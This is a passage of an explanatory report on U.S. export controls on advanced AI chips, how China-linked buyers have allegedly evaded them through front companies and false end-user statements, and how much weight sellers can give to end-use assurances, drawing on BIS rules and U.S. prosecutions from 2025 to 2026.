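# Evasion of U.S. AI Chip Export Controls by China-Linked Buyers: The Case Record and the Reliability of End-Use Assurances

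## U.S. chip export law and the assurances buyers give

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most capable AI chips to China. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Most of the chips at issue are Nvidia's, and most are sold inside AI servers, which typically hold four to eight chips each. U.S. prosecutions, enforcement records and press investigations describe China-linked buyers obtaining these chips despite the licence requirement, usually through diversion, in which someone declares one user, place or purpose for the chips and then redirects them to another.

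Before a server ships, the buyer says who will use it, where and for what. Any such statement or promise is an end-use assurance. The seller, often on another continent, decides whether to believe it, and diversion depends on the seller accepting it. U.S. law requires less of the seller at this point than an outsider might expect.

### The statute and the chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces U.S. export controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. These powers include keeping a list of controlled items and requiring licences for their export, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations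 (EAR), the rules that determine which goods need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses.

On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing that required a licence to export chips above set performance levels, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to anywhere in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, which fell outside the rule. New rules that took effect on 17 November 2023 covered the H800 as well. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as further restricting China's ability to obtain technology for military modernisation. BIS presented them as closing loopholes in the 2022 rule, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed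 the H20, which the Financial Times, in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, described as a less powerful chip tailored to the Biden-era limits. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Chip Export Controls Keep Failing Against Chinese Demand*. BIS has since loosened its policy on the more powerful H200, and from January 2026 has considered applications to export it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

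Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates. This headquarters test was the most important change of 2023 for anyone assessing a buyer's statement. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the test part of a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirement, and sellers later asked whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. In June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test applies to products containing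 the chips as well as to bare chips.

Before 19 November 2026, BIS enforced no general licence requirement on shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. A Malaysian company could ordinarily buy H100 servers without a licence if its owners were Malaysian, but not if it had a Chinese parent. A rule that took effect that day added a licence requirement for all five countries, although its main purpose was to control remote access to chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers and users with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent, so whether a sale needs a licence can still depend on a statement about who owns the buyer.

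BIS also requires a licence to send controlled goods to any company on its Entity List. It encourages sellers to screen customers against a wider government database that includes the list, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* describes. Screening only matches names, so it does not flag a newly registered company that is not in the database. In September 2025 BIS added a requirement that a seller who knows a listed company owns part of its customer must find out how large the share is, or seek a licence if it cannot. In November 2025 BIS suspended that requirement until 9 November 2026.

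### Goods that stay under U.S. law abroad

U.S. export law continues to apply to a chip after it leaves the country. The U.S. government advises foreign companies that "the law follows the goods," as quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). ECRA gives BIS authority over reexports (sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (passing it to a new user, or putting it to a new use, within the same foreign country). A reseller in Singapore that lawfully bought H100 servers from an American firm therefore needs a U.S. licence to send them on to Shanghai, just as a seller in Texas would.

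Enforcing that rule abroad is harder. BIS can on its own impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but a criminal case against someone overseas requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then an extradition. Tracing chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which Avellar and Grunewald consider impractical without the foreign government's formal cooperation.

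### Knowledge, willfulness and penalties

Whether a seller is at fault for shipping on a false assurance depends largely on what the seller knew. BIS defines "knowledge" broadly in the EAR to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The same definition applies to "reason to know" and "reason to believe". A seller who disregarded facts that made it highly probable the chips were bound for China therefore cannot use as a defence that nobody told it so.

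BIS has applied the full breadth of this definition. On 28 July 2025, BIS and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips, over exports to China. The company agreed to plead guilty in the criminal case. In *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, Carlson (2025) points out that the civil settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not just on actual knowledge. Carlson regards this as an escalation.

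A criminal conviction requires proof of more than a civil penalty does. The export-control section of the U.S. Code headed *Penalties* makes a violation a crime only if the person acted "willfully", which U.S. courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A seller who shipped despite being aware of a high probability of diversion may therefore owe a civil penalty even when the evidence is too weak for a criminal conviction.

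The civil penalty clause has no state-of-mind requirement, so BIS can seek a fine for a simple unlicensed shipment to China regardless of what the exporter believed. Knowledge matters in a civil case when the specific prohibition requires it. One example is the ban on selling, financing, forwarding or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The maximum criminal penalty for each violation is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The civil maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $50 million server order, the civil maximum is $100 million, a hundred times the maximum criminal fine. The $300,000 figure generally rises each year with inflation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. BIS can also revoke the offender's licences and prohibit it from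 exporting. A conviction can add prison, forfeiture of goods and proceeds, and up to ten years without export privileges.

Buyers can also be liable. The statute forbids false or misleading statements to U.S. agencies in connection with an export, reexport or transfer, whether made directly or "indirectly through any other person". A buyer can therefore violate the statute by giving a seller false information about the end user that the seller then repeats in its export filings, even if the seller acts in good faith.

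### Red flags and self-blinding

A red flag is a sign of possible diversion that obliges a seller to inquire further. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the EAR, explains how a seller should check for red flags and respond to them. The seller first looks for anything abnormal in the transaction. If it finds nothing, it may rely on what the customer has told it, and it has no duty to verify or "go behind" the customer's representations unless the EAR expressly requires it. If something does look abnormal, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user and the final destination, and then weigh all the information again. It may proceed if the explanation is satisfactory. Otherwise, it should refrain from the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that goes ahead without a satisfactory explanation risks having had "knowledge" in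 the legal sense.

Many of the listed flags are older than the chip rules and apply to any trade. For example, a customer has little or no business background, orders a product that does not fit its line of work (BIS's example is a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers), declines routine installation, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. A more recent flag covers orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS mentions advanced computing items as a case where the seller would typically have that information.

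Sellers may not escape these duties by deliberately avoiding information. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales force to tell customers not to discuss the actual end use. Such a policy usually counts against the company as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, so a salesperson's knowledge can make the company liable even if its compliance department did not know.

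On 13 May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Several describe a company that may exist only to buy chips: it never received such chips before October 2022, it has little or no presence online, or it gives a residential address for an order far too large for personal use. Others concern the site, such as an unknown installation address or a data centre whose operator cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. Plenty of honest companies bought their first AI chips after October 2022, so a first purchase since then is weak evidence of diversion. An order for servers that the named building cannot power is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to explain innocently.

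A seller may lawfully take an end user's word if nothing looks wrong, but a false end user with consistent papers and a credible business may raise no red flags.

### From chip designer to data centre

An AI server can pass through several owners before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chips and sells some of them directly to the companies that will use them. It sells others to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which build them into servers and sell those to customers or distributors. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These rarely sell to end customers and instead work through resellers, a much more scattered network of smaller firms around the world. The resellers supply data centres, which may rent out their computing power to tenants (infrastructure as a service), in which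 case the company that owns the servers is not the one using them.

Each seller in this chain normally vets only its immediate customer. In the longest version of the chain, Nvidia checks the server maker, the server maker checks the distributor, the distributor checks the reseller, and only the reseller deals with the data centre. Nvidia then learns the final user's name, if at all, through three firms that each earn money from the sale. Liability is similarly limited. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

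BIS tries to close this gap by recommending that every customer promise to comply with the EAR and to pass the same requirements down to its own customers. The promise gives later buyers notice of the law, but the first seller cannot use it to check on the final buyer.

### Four kinds of assurance

The word "assurance" covers promises that differ in who makes them, who receives them and who is in a position to test them.

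| Who assures whom | Usual form | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer to seller | End-user certificate | The seller; BIS, if it later investigates |
| Exporter to BIS | Licence application with supporting documents | BIS and other reviewing agencies, before they decide |
| Company to U.S. government | Term of a settlement, or condition of a licence or other authorisation | BIS, through reports, records and visits |
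| Government to government | Agreement or official undertaking | Officials of the two states |

Most sales turn on the end-user certificate, the signed document in which a buyer gives an end-use assurance to a seller. BIS recommends in its May 2025 guidance that it contain:

- the customer's name, address, line of business, website and role in the transaction, with a copy of the business licence if the customer is new;
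- what the customer will do with the items: use them, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out their computing power;
- the name and address of the end user, if that is someone else, and the addresses for delivery and installation;
- the location of the headquarters of the customer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents;
- a list of the items with their export classification numbers;
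- a promise to comply with the EAR and, from a company that rents out computing power, an attestation that it is not giving access for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries;
- the signature, title and contact details of the person certifying, with the date.

BIS also wants the customer to certify that it will not pass the chips on for restricted military-intelligence uses or for weapons of mass destruction. It advises sellers to ask the data centre for a separate attestation that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building can run the servers.

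The seller checks all this. BIS tells exporters to read the certificate for errors and omissions, such as a telephone number from the wrong country, and to treat a refusal to attest as a possible red flag. Visiting the data centre, or sending an independent auditor, is only a "best practice". For a sale that needs no licence, no official has to approve the certificate before the goods leave. BIS can demand a company's records, though Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically the agency reviews export documents. They rate document checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect such checks, used alone, to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

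An exporter's assurance to BIS carries more legal weight. A licence applicant must obtain documentary evidence about the transaction, and the statute treats its representations as continuing in effect. If a material fact or intention changes, the applicant must notify the Commerce Department in writing as soon as it has information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change. But much of what an exporter certifies comes from others. Applicants under the January 2026 policy on the H200, for example, must get their list of remote users from the Chinese customer or another party that knows who they are. Exporters also make a more limited statement when they ship without applying for a licence. By entering the code NLR ("no license required") in the electronic filing that precedes a shipment, they certify that the sale does not need one. BIS and the customs service can see those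 filings, but the public cannot.

Companies make promises directly to the government when they settle an enforcement case or accept an authorisation with conditions. For example, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User programme on 2 October 2024 for data centres that want to receive advanced chips as trusted users. Participants must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The logs give inspectors a running record of which chips should be in the building, which an ordinary end-user certificate does not provide.

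Finally, governments can give assurances to one another. They can promise to police resale on their own territory or to admit American officials for end-use checks, which are visits before or after shipment to verify what the buyer declared. ECRA authorises BIS to conduct these checks, but it cannot require another state to allow them.

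## The cases, what each has proved, and who counts as PRC-linked

The Justice Department brought at least six AI chip cases involving China between August 2025 and December 2026. These cases are the best public evidence of how end-use assurances fail, because prosecutors can obtain the messages, bank transfers and shipping papers that a seller never sees. But many of the defendants have admitted nothing, and at least three have pleaded not guilty, so what a seller can safely learn from a case depends on how far it has gone in court.

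### Ranking the evidence

The types of evidence on diversion, ranked roughly from strongest to weakest, are a conviction at trial, a guilty plea, a regulator's final finding, an indictment, a criminal complaint, investigative reporting, and trade or procurement data.

The known convictions in the six cases came from guilty pleas, which rest on the defendant's own admission. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt at trial, including willfulness where the charge requires it, and the defence had no trial witnesses to challenge. Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Their pleas are strong evidence about their own conduct but much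 weaker evidence about anyone else in the scheme.

Defendants who plead guilty often have a reason to help the prosecution. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence, Covering Katy News reported. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker in the Super Micro server case, must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Sun knows the scheme from the inside, but Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Liaw's lawyers have yet to cross-examine Sun before a jury.

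A regulator's finding deserves more weight than an untested indictment if it is final and the company has admitted the conduct. It still proves less than a criminal conviction, since BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing willfulness. An Entity List entry is weaker evidence than a settlement. The agencies that decide on entries can list an organisation without a prior hearing if they have reasonable cause to believe it is acting against U.S. security or foreign policy interests.

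Indictments and complaints are both accusations. A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's side, and the standard is probable cause, which is far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A complaint needs only an investigator's sworn statement and a judge's agreement that it shows probable cause. In both, quoted messages and bank records are better evidence than prosecutors' descriptions of what defendants intended. A defendant may dispute what a message meant but will find it hard to deny having sent it. However, a jury may never see some of this material. In one of the five cases that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge excluded key evidence.

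Reporters can investigate companies that no prosecutor has charged, and they often publish before any charges are filed. But they cannot compel anyone to hand over documents, and readers usually cannot check an anonymous source. Press accounts also confuse the stages of a case. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* called the charges against three people in the Atlanta case an indictment, but they were complaints issued on 20 March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Government headlines can mislead too. A hurried reader could take the title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) for a verdict, although the release announces an arrest.

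Trade and procurement data are the weakest evidence about any particular buyer. A customs entry gives the declared product, value and destination, which may be false in a diversion case. A Chinese university's tender for H100 servers is evidence that the university wanted them, but a supplier may never have delivered any. Such data are more useful for spotting unusual flows to investigate.

### Counting the prosecutions

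Published counts differ mainly because writers include different cases. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four cases and 11 people: four in Tampa, three in Houston, three in the Super Micro case and one in the case of Earthmade Computer, a California reseller. Two days later, EconoTimes counted five cases and 14 defendants. Dennis left out the Atlanta case, which has three defendants, and an August 2025 case in the Los Angeles area, which has two and involves a company called ALX Solutions.

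EconoTimes could have reached its total of 14 by adding either case to Dennis's eleven defendants. The Atlanta case adds three defendants, and the ALX case adds two, or three if Hao Global is counted as a defendant alongside Hsu. Including both cases gives six cases and 16 individual defendants by the end of November 2026. On 8 December prosecutors added a seventeenth, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Super Micro case. Counting Hao Global, there are 18 defendants in all.

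Prosecutors added Shao through a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one under the same docket, *United States v. Liaw*, 26 Cr. 100, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The addition therefore did not create a seventh case. In Houston, the Justice Department treats Operation Gatekeeper as one investigation but charged Hsu, Fanyue "Tom" Gong and Benlin Yuan separately, so counting court files gives a higher total than counting schemes. Including foreign prosecutions would raise the total further. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

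The Earthmade case has reached indictment but not conviction. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that a grand jury indicted the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026. Federal agents arrested him two days later. *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) is a likely source of confusion because the page's summary refers to the conviction of a Super Micro contractor, while the article discusses Lui's indictment. The contractor is presumably Sun, who had pleaded guilty a few days before.

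The newest plea is in Tampa. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a Tampa man who had used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty to federal export violations. His plea does not by itself settle the charges against the other three defendants.

The table lists the Houston pleas and the contested Houston charges in separate rows. "Not stated" means the public accounts of the case do not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme.

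| Case and defendants | Chips | Value and what it measures | Declared user or destination | How detected | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles (ALX Solutions):** Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | H100 and others | Tens of millions of dollars, allegedly shipped | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Complaint relies on export and payment records | Charged by complaint, August 2025 |
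| **Houston:** Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global LLC | H100, H200 | At least $160 million, shipped or attempted | False recipients on shipping papers | Not stated | Both pleaded guilty, 10 October 2025; Hsu's sentencing set for 18 February 2026 |
| **Houston:** Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Nvidia chips, models not stated | No separate total | U.S. customers, or customers in countries that needed no licence | Not stated; agents detained some goods | Arrested November and December 2025; both pleaded not guilty |
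| **Tampa (Janford Realtor):** Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | 400 A100 allegedly shipped; 50 H200 stopped | $3.89 million, wired from China | Janford Realtor, as buyer | Not stated; agents stopped the H200 shipment | Charged November 2025; one guilty plea reported 8 December 2026 |
| **Atlanta:** Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | 600 servers with controlled chips; later, another 500 | About $170 million for the first order, attempted | Two companies in Thailand | Server seller's compliance review; chip maker could not verify the end user | Charged by complaint, March 2026 |
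| **New York (Super Micro):** Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun, Shuwei Shao | H200, B200 | $2.5 billion, sold to an intermediary; $510 million of it allegedly sent on to China | A company in Southeast Asia | Not stated | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026, sentencing set for 8 September 2027; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao fugitives, December 2026 |
| **Los Angeles (Earthmade):** Greg Lui | Servers with U.S.-made AI chips | More than $300 million, allegedly shipped; $176 million, wired by two Malaysian shipping companies | Permitted users, through Malaysia and Singapore | Not stated | Indicted 29 September 2026; arrested 1 October |

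None of these entries includes a prison term. EconoTimes mentions "judgments" in the cases it reviewed but does not link them to particular defendants, so the Houston court file is the place to check for Hsu's sentence. Accounts of the Super Micro case disagree on dates. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) puts Sun's plea on 8 October and Liaw's trial in March 2027. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November and says Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027. Constantin reported the plea on 10 October, which supports the earlier date for Sun. EconoTimes published later than Patel, so its date for Liaw is probably more current.

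The values in the table cannot be added up to get a total for chips that reached China. Dennis arrived at roughly $974 million in "diverted chips and servers" by adding $510 million from the Super Micro case, $300 million from Earthmade, $160 million from Houston and $3.89 million from Tampa. The Houston amount includes attempted exports, and the Tampa amount is what the defendants allegedly received in payment. Dennis acknowledges in the notes to a chart that each figure measures something slightly different. Replacing the $510 million with the full $2.5 billion in sales to the Super Micro intermediary would bring the total to almost $3 billion without adding any chips that prosecutors had traced to China. Including Atlanta would add another $170 million for an order the seller never filled. Nvidia told CRN that the people behind the Atlanta orders "did not receive GPUs from us".

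The Atlanta case is also the only one in the table in which, according to public documents, the sellers' own checks stopped the order. Criminal cases overrepresent the assurances that sellers accepted, because a seller that turns away a doubtful buyer usually has no reason to announce it, and prosecutors may never hear of the attempt. Sellers' checks may therefore stop more orders than the table suggests.

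### Who counts as PRC-linked

A buyer or purchase is PRC-linked if documents tie it to the People's Republic of China in at least one of these ways: the final customer is there, the money for the chips comes from there, a company based there owns the buyer, or someone working from there organises the purchase. The tie may be admitted or only alleged, and any use of the term should make clear which. Citizenship, birthplace and ethnicity do not count as ties. Justice Department announcements routinely give defendants' nationality, which helps identify them but is not evidence of where a server went.

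The purchases by Hsu and Hao Global were PRC-linked through both their funding and their destination. More than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and the company originated in China, and the chips ultimately went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations. A seller that checked only citizenship and place of registration would have found no connection to China, because Hsu is an American citizen, according to Arnold & Porter (2025), and Hao Global was a Texas company.

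A purchase can be PRC-linked without everyone who handled the goods being PRC-linked. In the Tampa case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged two U.S. citizens and two Chinese nationals with the same conspiracy. Fortune (2025) reported from the indictment that one of the Americans, Raymond, solely owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, the Florida front company was PRC-linked through its funding. Selling to such a buyer does not by itself make an American distributor PRC-linked, although the distributor may have broken the law if it knew where the chips were going.

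Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, formerly general manager of Super Micro's Taiwan business, is a citizen of Taiwan. Liaw, Chang's co-defendant, is a U.S. citizen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Neither nationality affects whether the sales count as PRC-linked. Prosecutors allege that the final customers were in China, which would make the sales PRC-linked. An order that Chang had arranged for a genuine data centre in Taipei would not be PRC-linked.

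Yuan's case involves two ties to the PRC. Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran an IT services company in Virginia, the U.S. subsidiary of a large Beijing-based company. Anything the subsidiary buys is PRC-linked through ownership, even a server that never leaves Virginia. The charges, however, allege that Yuan worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to get chips out of the United States. If prosecutors prove that, the case is PRC-linked through the organisers and the intended destination, and the subsidiary's ownership adds little.

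Ownership can therefore make a purchase PRC-linked without making it illegal. The headquarters test in U.S. export law applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. A sale between companies inside the United States is not ordinarily an export, even if the buyer's parent is in Beijing. The seller would face legal risk if it knew the buyer planned to send the servers overseas without a required licence.

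Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is harder to classify. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The Justice Department says Shao also owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a Chinese citizen, but the purchases would count as PRC-linked because of their alleged funding, organiser and final customers. Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and has announced an internal inquiry.

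The money test covers only Chinese money that pays for the chips in question. A Singapore company is not PRC-linked just because it has a small Chinese shareholder or an ordinary loan from a Chinese bank. Without this limit, the test would cover a large part of Asian business. A seller can ask who is funding an order and compare the answer with the account the payment comes from, but a buyer can defeat this check by routing the money through an intermediary.

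The headquarters test covers only one of the four ties. A Malaysian-owned company that pays for servers with a Chinese customer's deposit passes that test, but the deposit is a good reason to ask where the servers will go.

### Evasion and lawful avoidance

Some of the advanced chips in China arrived legally, and Chinese companies have legally used others that never entered the country. Evasion means obtaining controlled chips by breaking the licence rules, usually with a false statement, while avoidance means obtaining chips or computing power in a way the rules allow. Only evasion involves an end-use assurance that was false from the start or that someone later broke.

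Stockpiling is the simplest form of avoidance. A Chinese company that imported A100 chips in early 2022 needed no licence under the October 2022 rule and could keep using them after it took effect. An A100 in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of smuggling unless its serial number or purchase date places the export after the rule. Nvidia released the B200 when the controls were already in force, so nobody in China could have stockpiled it beforehand. BIS can now license exports of the H200 to China, and a licensed chip looks the same as a smuggled one, so determining how an H200 got there requires more than the model number, such as the export papers.

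Chinese buyers could also lawfully order the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to stay below the export limits, until the U.S. government restricted those chips too. These sales gave China substantial computing power. An estimate of smuggling based on the number of Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres will be too high unless it excludes the chips sold lawfully.

Renting is the form of avoidance closest to evasion. A Chinese AI company can rent computing time at a data centre in Malaysia and send its data over the internet while the chips stay there. Before 19 November 2026 this was generally lawful if the data centre had acquired its servers legally and the work did not serve a prohibited military or weapons purpose. It became evasion if the operator had obtained the servers with a false statement, for example by concealing a Chinese parent company or by falsely telling a seller who asked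 that it would not rent to Chinese customers.

Another route runs through Chinese-owned companies in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation, which found that some of these companies had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. The purchases were PRC-linked through ownership, but ownership alone does not establish whether anyone evaded the controls. That depends on when the chips left the United States, who received them, and whether that shipment needed a licence. Leasing out machines that remain in Texas therefore raises different questions from selling them to a company in Jakarta.

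### What changed on 19 November 2026

Until that date, sellers mostly needed to establish where the chips would go, who owned the company receiving them, and whether that company planned a prohibited use. Under the new rule, whether the chips need a licence also depends on which data centre customers use them remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

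A Malaysian-owned operator might buy H100 servers for a building in Johor and rent most of them to an AI company in Beijing. In October 2026 it could ordinarily have bought the servers without a licence and truthfully told the seller that they would stay in Johor. In December the same purchase would need a licence because of the tenant. Even without that tenant, it would need one because Malaysia is one of the five countries that the rule added.

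The change in destination rules also affects the smuggling routes in the table. In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes described, the shipments' documents listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. They appeared valid when the goods left the United States because those destinations did not then require licences. The alleged crime was sending the goods on to China. Someone using the same route now would have to obtain a licence for the first leg, falsely claim the exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, or ship without authorisation. Each of these gives the seller or BIS something to check before the goods leave. The exclusion also gives buyers a new reason to present themselves as American, so a seller needs evidence of who ultimately controls the company, not just a U.S. address.

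The rule did not ban Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that supplies them with less than a significant amount does not trigger the remote-access requirement, and BIS can license larger arrangements. If a Chinese company lawfully trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia in 2025, that was not evasion, even though the same arrangement might need a licence now. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has settled the final text, so the details may change.

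Under the rule, an assurance that the servers will stay in Malaysia is not enough for a seller, even if it is true. The seller also needs to know the names of the main tenants, where their parent companies are located and what share of the computing power each will use. Those facts are harder to verify than an address, because an operator can give a new tenant access in an afternoon without moving any servers.

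## Checking who the buyer is: front companies and false end users

A seller first checks whether the buyer is a real company, is buying for itself, and has any use for AI servers. Prosecutors allege that buyers deceived the seller or bypassed this check in three cases. ALX Solutions, in California, named a customer in Singapore that U.S. officers could not find at its stated address. Janford Realtor, a Florida property company, did no property business. In the Atlanta case, three people allegedly ordered servers in the names of Thai companies when the real customers were in China. According to prosecutors, chips reached China in the ALX and Janford cases, but the Atlanta orders fell through.

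ALX and Janford were American companies buying from American suppliers. A domestic sale is not ordinarily an export, so the supplier usually files no export declaration. The front company becomes the exporter when it ships the goods abroad. A supplier that checks only whether its customer is in a permitted country will find nothing wrong with a California or Florida address.

### ALX Solutions and the missing Singapore customer

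Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions from El Monte, near Los Angeles. The company was founded shortly after the October 2022 chip controls, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. It therefore had no record of buying such chips before they needed a licence, and BIS now treats that as a red flag. Prosecutors allege that from October 2022 to July 2025, Geng and Yang exported controlled chips to China without a licence. Export records show that a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones went to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

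Between August 2023 and July 2024, ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Super Micro and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million listed a Singapore company as the customer, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China*. That would be $142,000 per chip for 200 chips, several times the usual price of an H100, so the invoice probably covered a larger order or included other goods. U.S. export control officers found that the Singapore company did not exist at the address ALX had given.

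The payments are harder to explain innocently than an empty address, which could result from a recent move. The companies to which ALX supposedly exported the goods never paid for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Prosecutors infer from this that the real customers were in China, although they do not name any in their announcement.

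Super Micro would not normally have seen those transfers, because they went to ALX. But it could have sent someone to the Singapore address or asked ALX for its customer's purchase order and proof of payment. Prosecutors charged only Geng and Yang in the complaint. Super Micro did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

In the week before the Justice Department announced the case, agents searched ALX's office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say they found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade U.S. export law. A missing customer suggests that the declared end user was false, and the messages are relevant to whether the defendants acted willfully.

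The ALX case has probably moved beyond the complaint. Clough (2026), in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, reported that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles on 16 January 2026 to a conspiracy charge over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy. The place, the offence and the value all fit ALX, and the other Los Angeles case, Earthmade, did not reach an indictment until September. These details do not show whether the defendant was Geng or Yang, or whether the person who pleaded guilty in January was the one sentenced in June. Anyone relying on a conviction here would need to confirm the name in the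 court file.

### Janford Realtor and the accused supplier

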